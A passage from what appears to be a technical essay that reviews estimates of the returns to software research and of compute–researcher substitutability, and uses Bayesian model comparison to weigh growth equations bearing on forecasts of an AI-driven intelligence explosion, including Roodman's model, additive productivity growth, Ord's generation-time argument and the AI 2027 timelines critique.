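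Fitting the law by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the record most probable, gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. If the error is roughly normal, the probability that r exceeds one is about 12%. Effort and efficiency moved together much less closely than in the US productivity record, so λ and β could also be estimated separately, with standard errors below 0.1.

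Erdil and colleagues then fitted the law to the first 80% of the readings and used it to predict the rest. They chose this split so that the first part included 2020, when neural networks made Stockfish's efficiency jump. The later readings were about 16 times as probable under the law as under a version in which research effort has no effect, which they consider a slight advantage for the law.

Dividing efficiency's growth rate (55% a year) by testing's (23%) gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted r. This shortcut assumes balanced growth, and Stockfish was probably far from it, because with the fitted λ, half of any gap from balanced growth takes about eight years to close, and the record covers only eleven.

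For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, and they measured research effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject. With so little data, they used Bayesian inference with half-Cauchy priors on λ and β. These imply a prior on r with a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.027 to 37.5.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
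|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

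In computer vision, a single data point narrowed the range for r from a factor of 1,400 to a factor of three. It could do this because the growth rates imply that the number of authors rose about 600-fold in ten years, enough for progress to settle near balanced growth under most values of λ. In linear programming, the number of authors rose only about fourfold in twenty years, and the range for r still spans a factor of 13.

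The prior on the starting pace of progress, which is less visible, also affected the estimates of r. Erdil and colleagues centred it on the pace that balanced growth would imply. They warn that this choice matters a lot, because when progress is slower than that, a low r accounts for part of the shortfall in the fit. All four Bayesian medians are indeed below the simple ratio. So even priors that look almost uninformative include an assumption about how close each field was to balanced growth.

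Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four. It describes none of those four as significantly above one, although the interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28.

### Language models

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill extended this work to language models. They first used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, with similarly loose priors. Their central estimate for language models was above one and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the intervals were wide and overlapped.

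Papers are a poor measure of what happens inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. In logarithmic terms, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1 (roughly a tripling). They gave compute a weight of 0.67, based on its share of research spending. If progress was steady,

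r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The weight hardly affects this result. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity, raises the share to about 75%. Across that range, r moves only from 0.99 to 0.93.

But the weight matters a lot once hardware stops growing. If σ is one and AI researchers multiply while compute for experiments stays fixed, only the thinking part of research effort grows. The quantity that has to exceed one is then (1 − 0.67) × r, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that cutting their estimates to a third puts all of them below one, including those based on papers. The OpenAI figure would be 0.40 with a compute share of 59%, and 0.23 with a share of 75%.

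More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns to efficiency research at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

### Errors that the intervals leave out

All these intervals assume that the researchers measured the right inputs and outputs. In computer vision, an author counts only if a database of papers labels their work as both computer vision and deep learning. Few vision researchers used deep learning in 2012, so this count may overstate how much research effort grew. If the effort behind the progress rose 60-fold rather than 600-fold, dividing the growth rates would give r of about 2.3 instead of 1.45.

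Ideas also cross between fields. Language models use residual connections, a way of passing information around layers of a network, which came largely from computer vision research. A count of language papers omits that research. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI measure omits academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than in companies. If the combined effort grew by 0.8 a year instead of 1.15, r would be about 1.4 instead of 0.96.

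Nobody has a good rule for deciding how much outside research to include. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but they dropped the case because they couldn't construct a series that covered all the relevant work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Researchers who study AI software can't really drop their case, because r for AI software is the number they need.

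The measures of progress also have problems. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues started from a paper whose abstract reports that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. From this, they applied the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to software as well. The highest r in the table therefore depends on a sentence in an abstract, and its interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the software doubling time.

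Some of the records also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The computer vision data measure how much compute it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs. Either could improve without increasing the number of AI researchers the same chips can run.

For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and assumed that the rate was constant. They consider the evidence for this weak and note that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, research effort and progress didn't have the steady relationship that the calculation requires.

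Even the chess record has a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. People may test more changes when an engine seems promising, so expected progress may increase effort, just as effort increases progress. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but didn't find any.

A modeller can allow for some of this by widening the intervals. Suppose the modeller is 90% confident that the estimated ratio of growth rates in computer vision is within a factor of two of the true value. Combining that error with the published interval widens it from 0.8–2.4 to about 0.6–3.4, and lowers the probability that r exceeds one from roughly 85% to 74%. But the factor of two is a guess, and widening the interval symmetrically won't correct for errors that mostly go one way.

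### Estimating σ from company spending

The adjustment for fixed hardware assumed that σ is one. Before 2025 there was little basis for any particular value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post in which Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate. The closest evidence came from outside AI. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimated a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and research workers in the US between 1968 and 2019, using patent applications as the output.

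Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for leading AI companies. They show how the condition for accelerating progress depends on σ when AI does the research and hardware is fixed. If σ is above one, the condition is r > 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly one, r times the weight on researchers must exceed one. If σ is below one, compute eventually limits research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative. A negative β would mean that human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

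Their method uses prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Let C be research compute, H the number of researchers, w the wage and q the price of a unit of compute. With the constant-elasticity production function, minimising costs gives

ln(C/H) = constant + σ ln(w/q)

The slope of a regression of ln(C/H) on ln(w/q) is therefore an estimate of σ.

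Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (The years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.) Staff numbers come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are the rental rates of the chips each company probably used.

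Research compute is the weakest data series. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their regression gave σ = 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy to substitute for each other.

### Why training compute reverses the answer

The first equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and 2024. But researchers may have to test their ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, which have grown enormously. In a second specification, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute, C, with the number of near-frontier experiments it is enough to run. That number is proportional to C/T, where T is the compute used to train the company's models.

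The price of such an experiment is proportional to qT. Replacing C with C/T and q with qT in the first equation, then moving the extra terms to the right, gives

ln(C/H) = constant + σ ln(w/q) + (1 − σ) ln T

When the regression includes training compute, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

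One history can support both answers. Suppose a company's research compute rises 380-fold while the price of compute falls to a tenth and wages and staff stay the same. Compute per researcher has risen by a much larger factor than its price has fallen, so the first equation gives σ = ln 380 / ln 10 = 2.58.

If training compute also rose 380-fold, a near-frontier experiment takes 380 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 38 times as much. The company still runs as many experiments per researcher as before, so the higher price didn't make it replace any experiments with researchers, and σ is zero. In the first account the company bought more compute because compute had become cheaper, whereas here it had no substitute for experiments and kept paying for them as they became more expensive.

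The data can't easily distinguish between these accounts. Whitfill and Wu set C to a third of T everywhere, so C/T, and with it the number of near-frontier experiments, is constant by assumption. The second regression really measures whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages were relatively high. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

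The second specification explains 98% of the variation in ln(C/H), compared with 86% for the first. But T is on both sides of the equation, as part of C on the left, so a close fit is almost guaranteed, and the difference can't be taken at face value as making the second specification overwhelmingly more probable. Whitfill and Wu say the first specification has relatively better data, but they point out that if it were right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ.

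They reran both regressions on different subsets of the data and with another way of calculating compute prices. The standard errors in brackets include their uncertainty about the data.

| Data | σ, compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards, 16 firm-years | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024, 23 firm-years | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
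| DeepMind only, 11 firm-years | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Changing the compute prices moves the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but that is true only of the second column of estimates. They also used local wages as an instrument, in case a hidden change in productivity had affected both wages and compute use, and got 2.77 and 0.13.

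### A posterior with two peaks

A modeller who finds both specifications credible can't sensibly average the two estimates. With hardware and the size of training runs fixed, σ plays the same role in both, so the posterior for σ is a mixture:

p(σ | data) = P₁ p₁(σ | data) + P₂ p₂(σ | data)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two specifications, and p₁ and p₂ are the posteriors under each. Suppose both specifications have a probability of one half, the prior on σ is uniform between 0 and 5, and the errors are normal with the standard errors in the first row of the table. The posterior then has one peak at zero and another at about 2.6. Between them, near 1.15, the density is about a seventh of that at the 2.6 peak.

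The mean is 1.4, which neither specification supports. Summarising the posterior as a bell curve with the same mean and spread would put 31% of the probability between 0.9 and 1.9, compared with 8% in the actual mixture.

Widening the prior to run from 0 to 50 changes almost nothing. Both peaks stay in place because the data already confine σ to a small part of the range under each specification. Their relative weights also stay the same, since the wider prior lowers the prior density at both by the same factor. The remaining uncertainty is about which equation is right, and changing the prior on σ doesn't reduce it.

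In this example, the probability that σ exceeds one is 50%. If the modeller gave the first specification a probability of 80%, the answer would be 80%. The regressions are precise enough to place σ either above or below one under each specification, so the overall probability is just the probability the modeller assigns to the first specification.

The two peaks imply very different speed-ups in software progress. Forethought calculates that with σ of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold. A formula that gives thinking and compute equal weights and makes progress proportional to research effort produces the same figure. With σ of 0.25, the median under the second specification, this formula limits the speed-up to 26%. With σ of 2.6, the speed-up has no upper limit.

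### What experiments could add

More years of the same data wouldn't help much. If research compute is always assumed to be a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments will look just as constant in 2034. Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already extracted most of the value from existing data, and that controlled experiments are now the best way to learn more. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

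One of Ho and Whitfill's proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Suppose some teams keep their normal budget and others get a tenth of it. With equal weights on researchers and compute, the teams with less compute would do 46% as much research as the others if σ is 2.58, but only 13% as much if σ is 0.25. If teams with the same budget typically differ by a factor of about 2.2, then with ten teams in each group these predictions would differ by more than three standard errors.

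This assumes that a team's progress is proportional to its research effort (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, the gap between the predictions halves on a logarithmic scale, and the trial needs about four times as many teams. The experimenters could also estimate λ by randomising team size and scaling each team's compute to match.

The cost depends on who runs it. Salaries for twenty teams of five people would come to $25 million over six months, assuming each person is paid $500,000 a year. Compute would add about $20 million if its ratio to salaries matched that in OpenAI's 2024 budget. A large AI company would be paying most of this anyway, so it would mainly lose the research that ten teams couldn't do.

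Ho and Whitfill suggest two other kinds of experiment. One would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, compute is less of a bottleneck. The other would separate the contribution of better training data from that of better algorithms, for instance by training models on each pairing of old or new data with old or new algorithms. If most progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would lower their probability of a software intelligence explosion, though they add that AI might also improve the data.

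A trial of compute budgets wouldn't measure r directly, because software changes too little in six months to reveal β. Historical records identify the ratio λ/β, so a good estimate of λ would still help by giving β. But a λ estimated from small teams may be too high for a whole field, where many teams pursue the same ideas.

People who suddenly lose nine tenths of their compute may also waste some of the six months adjusting. Given years, they might find ways to manage with much less, which would make the long-run σ higher than the trial suggests. Teams on small budgets could also copy discoveries from teams on large ones, making compute look less necessary than it is. The participants would be people, whereas the forecasts depend on how millions of AI researchers would use a fixed stock of chips.

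The missing evidence about scale is the most expensive to collect. Testing whether an improvement works at the frontier requires a training run of that size, and Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations can afford one. They don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because researchers would still have to interpret the results with a model that might be wrong.

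## Choosing between growth equations when their parameters are unknown

The two estimates of σ came from two equations that both contained σ, so a wider prior on it didn't help to choose between them. But when modellers ask whether growth depends on the size of the economy or the level of technology, one of their equations has a parameter that the other lacks, and the width of that parameter's prior can determine which equation they choose.

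### A Bayes factor for steady growth

Suppose a modeller wants to know whether the growth rate depends on the level of output. Let b be the change in the growth rate, in percentage points, each time output doubles. One model fixes b at zero, which means exponential growth. The other gives b a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Historical data give an estimate b̂ with standard error s.

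The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If b is zero, b̂ differs from zero only because of noise, so it has a variance of s². If b comes from the prior, the spread of the prior adds to the noise and the variance is s² + τ². Dividing the second normal density by the first gives the Bayes factor in favour of dependence:

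BF = (1 + k²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × k²/(1 + k²)], where z = b̂/s and k = τ/s

If the estimate of b is 0.5 points per doubling with a standard error of 0.2, then z = 2.5, and a conventional significance test would reject b = 0 with a p-value of 0.012.

| Prior standard deviation τ | Bayes factor | P(growth depends on the level), from even odds | P(b > 0), if growth depends on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
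| 0.2 points (k = 1) | 3.4 to 1 for dependence | 77% | 96% |
| 2 points (k = 10) | 2.2 to 1 for dependence | 69% | 99% |
| 20 points (k = 100) | 4.4 to 1 against | 19% | 99% |

The last column shows that the posterior for b stops changing once the prior is wide enough, so a wide prior looks harmless to someone who only estimates b. But the Bayes factor keeps falling as the prior widens, and it favors no dependence once τ is about 23 times the standard error.

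It falls because a wide prior implies strong and mostly wrong predictions. With τ at 20 points, a doubling of output would probably move the growth rate by more than 10 points. The actual estimate was within one point of zero, a result that had only a 4% chance under this prior but nearly all the probability under the steady-growth model. The modeller meant the prior to express ignorance, but in the comparison it counts as a forecast.

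Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley effect or Bartlett's paradox. Harold Jeffreys described it in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957 with a version in which the prior stays the same and the record gets longer. If a record has 100 times as many independent observations, s falls to a tenth, and an estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero is only 0.05 points. With τ at 2 points, the evidence favored dependence by 2.2 to 1 in the shorter record, but is 4.4 to 1 against it in the longer one. That is fairly reasonable, since an estimate so close to zero suggests that b is zero. M. S. Bartlett pointed out, also in 1957, that widening the prior has the same effect with no new data, which is much harder to defend. In the limit of an infinitely wide prior, the evidence favors the steady-growth model whatever the estimate.

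### The standard remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose τ in units that someone can judge. A modeller who thinks a doubling of output rarely moves the growth rate by more than 2 points could set τ at 1 point, which gives a Bayes factor of 4.0 to 1 for dependence. It also helps to report the Bayes factor for a range of values of τ. No normal prior with mean zero gives more than 5.5 to 1 here, so under any such prior this estimate is at most moderate evidence for dependence.

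Some statisticians set the width by a rule, such as using a unit-information prior, which contains as much information as one observation. For a record of 100 observations, k is then 10 and the Bayes factor is 2.2. Using the Bayesian information criterion, a common formula for comparing models, is roughly equivalent to choosing this prior.

Another method uses part of the data to turn a flat prior into a proper one and the rest to compare the models. Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor uses a fraction f of the likelihood to make the prior proper. In this example, the Bayes factor is √f × exp[(1 − f)z²/2], which is 5.3 to 1 if f is a tenth and 2.2 to 1 if f is a hundredth. The modeller still has to choose f, but can't accidentally choose a prior that predicts 20-point jumps.

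A modeller can also skip the comparison and estimate b, on the grounds that nobody believes it is exactly zero. This works well for forecasts a few years ahead. But over many doublings, even a tiny positive b produces a very different future from b = 0, so the modeller still has to compare the two. The remaining option is to score each model on how well it forecasts data not used to fit it.

### Twelve thousand years of world output

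Steady exponential growth describes the very long run very poorly. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimates world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Output grew by an average of about 0.09% a year over that period, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which requires growth of 3.7% a year. No reasonable prior on b would make the steady-growth model fit this record.

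The harder choice is between equations that all allow growth to have sped up. Roodman, then at the research funder Open Philanthropy, used one in which the growth rate rises with the level of output Y. Without its random part, it is approximately

dY/dt = a Y^(1+B), which gives Y proportional to (t* − t)^(−1/B)

If B is positive, output becomes infinite at date t*. Roodman added random shocks using stochastic calculus, which is also used to model share prices. In his model, a shock such as the Black Death lowers output and slows later growth. He fitted the model by maximum likelihood and simulated 10,000 histories. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th simulated percentiles.

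The fitted exponent B is a little over 0.55, judging from Roodman's extrapolation without shocks. In that extrapolation, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, growing 61-fold as the time left before the explosion shrinks to about a tenth. With this B, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Simulations starting from 2019 give a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never explodes.

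The 10^69 figure has almost nothing to do with how likely an explosion is. Roodman notes that his ranges account for the randomness of history and uncertainty about the parameters, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. If a modeller gives even 5% probability to an equation in which growth levels off, the chance of no explosion is at least about 5%.

The historical data give reasons to doubt the equation. Roodman repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell among its predictions. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of three consecutive values that high anywhere in his 14 checks would be only about 1%. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. On the fitted curve, growth 28 years before the explosion should be about 6.4% a year,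 and the model's median forecast for 2020 was 7%, even though it was fitted to data up to 2019. Its forecasts can be wrong in this way because they depend on the level of output and not on how fast output has recently grown.

#### What the ancient data can support

Much of the output record is also partly assumed. Roodman (2020) admits that calling such old output "observed" stretches the truth. The starting figure is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so output mostly tracks population estimates. Thousands of years of output data are therefore much better evidence about whether larger populations grew faster than about whether richer economies did.

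Earlier fits of this kind tended to work only until about when they were made. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* finds faster-than-exponential growth in population up to 1970, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) ends its fit in 1973, which leaves out the decades that fit worst.

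*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) contrasts two trends. World economic growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and extending that pattern gives 30% within a few decades. But growth in income per person in the leading economies has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. The long-run record suggests a positive b, while the last 150 years suggest a b near zero.

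Davidson explains both accelerating and steady growth with one theory. For most of history, more ideas produced more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, richer families began having fewer children, which broke this loop. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas get harder to find, the theory predicts steady growth since then. Roodman's equation cannot represent this change, and it gives a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

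The theory has the advantage of fitting both trends, though someone who already knew about both built it. Its forecast depends on AI, because growth could accelerate again if AI systems can replace people in the loop. Ancient population figures can't show whether they will. In 2000, Robin Hanson proposed a sequence of exponential eras, which also describes the acceleration but makes the next jump much harder to date.

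Roodman reads the infinity as a sign of instability. He notes that real innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinite output, and that adding exhaustible natural resources to a related model turned the explosion into a collapse. He wrote his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), to test the standard expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. In the abstract of the version posted in 2026, he still gives 2047 and argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. That is true of the models he studied. It is a reason for a prior on the equation, but it doesn't improve the ancient data.

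### Evidence that productivity grows by constant steps

A shorter but better record supports the opposite conclusion. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares two equations for total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't account for. In the exponential model, productivity grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. In the additive model, it grows by a roughly constant amount, so its percentage growth falls as its level rises. Both models include random shocks and a trend that can drift over time.

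The additive model fits US data since 1947 very well. If productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at the start, 1.25% after 40 years, and 1% after 60. The additive model predicts this slowdown, which economists have puzzled over for decades, because a constant yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

#### Prior odds and predictive scores

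Jones and colleagues use US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942–46, and give the exponential model a prior probability of 90%. For each year, they estimate the current trend from the data up to that point, forecast productivity ten years ahead, and record the log of the probability density each model assigned to the actual outcome. They add up these logs for each model, and the difference between the two totals is their log Bayes factor. Because each forecast starts from a trend already estimated from data, neither model is penalized as it would be under a very wide prior.

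The additive model's probability stayed near its prior of 10% until about the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100%, apart from a dip in the 2000s. The rise came late partly because productivity growth sped up in the 1930s, which neither model predicted. With only the data from 1909 to 1949 that Robert Solow used in his 1957 study, the probability stays close to 10%.

These probabilities also depend on a scaling factor unrelated to productivity. Jones and colleagues multiply the log Bayes factor by 0.25 before converting it to a probability, because both models are approximations and the unscaled formula is too sensitive to noise. If the running totals differ by 20, the unscaled odds are 485 million to 1 for the additive model. Multiplying the log Bayes factor by 0.25 reduces the odds to 148 to 1, which raises a prior of 10% to 94%.

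Even that may be too confident, because the forecasts overlap. A forecast from 1950 to 1960 and one from 1951 to 1961 share nine years of surprises, so the sum counts nearly the same evidence up to ten times. Multiplying by 0.1 instead would turn the same difference of 20 into odds of 7.4 to 1 and a probability of 45%. Jones and colleagues get similar final probabilities with horizons of 5 and 15 years, so the result doesn't depend only on the ten-year forecasts.

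Forecast errors, which don't depend on a Bayes factor, also support the additive model. Its mean squared error at ten years is 0.068, against 0.158 for the exponential model. Across 23 countries since 1950, the additive model's typical error is 44% smaller in the median country. The text names Ireland as the one exception, but the table of errors shows Greece as the exception and the additive model doing clearly better in Ireland, so either the text or the table probably has the wrong country. Taiwan and South Korea also fit the additive model despite their growth "miracles", while the evidence from China is ambiguous.

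#### What additive growth implies for β

Jones and colleagues take their results to mean that the exponent on existing technology, 1−β, is close to zero, so β is about 1. That follows from the idea-production law only if research effort is constant, and US research effort has grown by about 5% a year. If dA/dt stays constant while R grows, then

λ g_R + (1 − β) g_A = 0, so β = 1 + λ g_R/g_A

Steady exponential growth gives β = λ g_R/g_A. At the same average growth rates, the additive model therefore implies a β exactly 1 higher. With λ = 0.5 and the US growth rates used earlier, β rises from about 1.8 to 2.8, and r falls from 0.27 to 0.18. Fitting only the exponential form would miss this difference, however wide the prior on β.

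None of this rules out acceleration over centuries. In the units Jones and colleagues use, the annual increase in productivity was around 0.02 before 1930 and around 0.07 by 1950. They cite other work by Philippon in which productivity grew linearly from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and again after that, with a larger annual increase in each period. The additive model forecasts well within such a period but can't predict when the next period will begin. An AI takeoff would presumably count as a new period, so the model's success since 1947 is only weak evidence against a takeoff.

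### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

AI takeoff models usually assume a power law, with dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this isn't true of every equation. For a general law dA/dt = f(A), the time it takes A to become infinite is

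t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's level to infinity

If f(A) = A^(1+ε) with ε above zero, the integral of 1/f(A) is finite. If f(A) = A ln A, the integral is ln(ln A), which grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. A still grows faster than any exponential, because its growth rate, ln A, rises without limit. A power law excludes this path, so no prior on λ and β, however wide, can give it any probability.

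A modeller would have great trouble telling a power law from a logarithmic law using early data. Suppose software efficiency, A, starts at 1 and is growing at a rate that would triple it each year. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the power law makes the growth rate proportional to A^0.2. A logarithmic law could instead make it proportional to 1 + 0.2 ln A. Both laws then give the same growth rate at the start and the same response to a small improvement in software.

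| Years from the start | Efficiency, power law | Efficiency, logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.2 times | 4.1 times |
| 2.3 | 32 times | 26 times |
| 4.1 | 100,000 times | 1,500 times |
| 4.6 | infinite | 5,400 times |

After a year the two laws differ by less than 2%, far less than published estimates of software progress differ from each other. How much the choice of law eventually matters depends on how efficient software can become. The logarithmic law reaches the limit 11 months later than the power law if software can become at most ten thousand times more efficient, and four years later if the limit is a trillion times.

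#### The time each loop takes

Ord concedes that A ln A falls in a narrow gap between exponential growth and explosion. His stronger argument is that improvement comes in steps. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute, and Ord calls the duration of this loop the generation time. Infinite growth in a finite time requires infinitely many loops, so the generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

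In Forethought's toy example, the first doubling takes 2 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into eight months. If each doubling needs one loop and no loop can take less than a month, software doubles only six times in those eight months and becomes 64 times better, which is still very fast but not infinite. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the loops, settle into a faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

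Measuring r over a limited range cannot confirm or exclude an explosion, because whether growth explodes depends on f(A) at every future level. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. If that pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though the first few rates look like the start of an explosion. He still counts a measured r above one as some evidence of an explosion, and says that even a tenfold speed-up of AI research could be dangerous.

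### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how much the choice of curve can affect a forecast. Its timelines model predicted when AI could do the coding of an AI company's researchers 30 times faster and 30 times more cheaply than they can. The model extrapolated time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes with a given reliability, here 80%.

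The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth in the horizon and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a computational physicist posted a detailed critique showing what that curve implies. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less, infinitely many doublings take

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀/α

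If the horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months (T₀) and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (α), the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. A 15-minute horizon takes about 29 months to reach 1.5 months of work, one forecaster's threshold. A 15-nanosecond horizon, which is 60 billion times shorter, would take just under 45 months, little more than a year longer.

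The model had a wide prior on T₀, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months, but it fixed α at 10%. This put all the probability for faster-than-exponential growth on a single shape, again a power law, in which the horizon's rate of increase is proportional to the horizon raised to the power 1.15. The critic fitted this curve to METR's 11 data points and compared it with an exponential whose exponent is quadratic in time. Both curves had three parameters and fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first reached an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

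He also found that the "exponential" curve was faster than exponential, because the model included a separate assumption that AI would speed up AI research. He checked this assumption without new data by applying it to past years. It implied that research had sped up by more than half since 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated the benefit of AI tools at 3–30%.

His argument that an infinite horizon makes no sense, because it would mean doing tasks that take a person forever, is weaker. Ord shows that some measures can become infinite without anything strange happening. If an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of h per hour of work, its 80% horizon is 0.22/h hours, which goes to infinity as h goes to zero. An infinite horizon would then mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests. But perfect reliability on those tasks needn't make an AI a superhuman coder,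 so this defence of infinite horizons weakens the forecast. METR's tasks also stop at 16 hours, so we can't tell from its data which curve is right at longer horizons.

In their reply defending the forecast, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged several errors, paid the critic a $500 bounty and promised corrections, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change their median date, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. They also challenged critics to produce a better model. The critic had declined to offer one and preferred plans that would work in many futures.

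Lifland had already revised the model when the critique appeared. The new version put a distribution on α, gave about a 90% chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, and moved the median date in his preferred method about two years later, to 2030. In December 2025, the team replaced it with a model that moved the date later again.

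## Priors borrowed from comparable cases

Any growth equation will have some parameters that nobody has measured in the field being modelled, though researchers may have measured them in other fields. Nobody knows r for AI research on a fixed stock of chips, for example, but researchers have estimated it for crop breeding, chip manufacturing and chess engines. A modeller can use those estimates to build a prior based on some evidence.

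### A distribution of fields

A hierarchical model treats the r of each field as a draw from one common distribution:

ln r_j = μ + τ z_j

Here r_j is the returns to research in field j, z_j is a standard normal draw, and μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of ln r across fields. The model assumes the fields are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the estimates, the modeller has no reason to expect a higher r in one field than in another.

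A field without measurements is one more draw. With n measured fields, the variance of its ln r is

τ² + τ²/n

The first term is the spread between fields, and the second is the uncertainty about the mean. Measuring more fields shrinks only the second, so a modeller who knew the average r of a thousand fields exactly would still not know whether the next field is typical.

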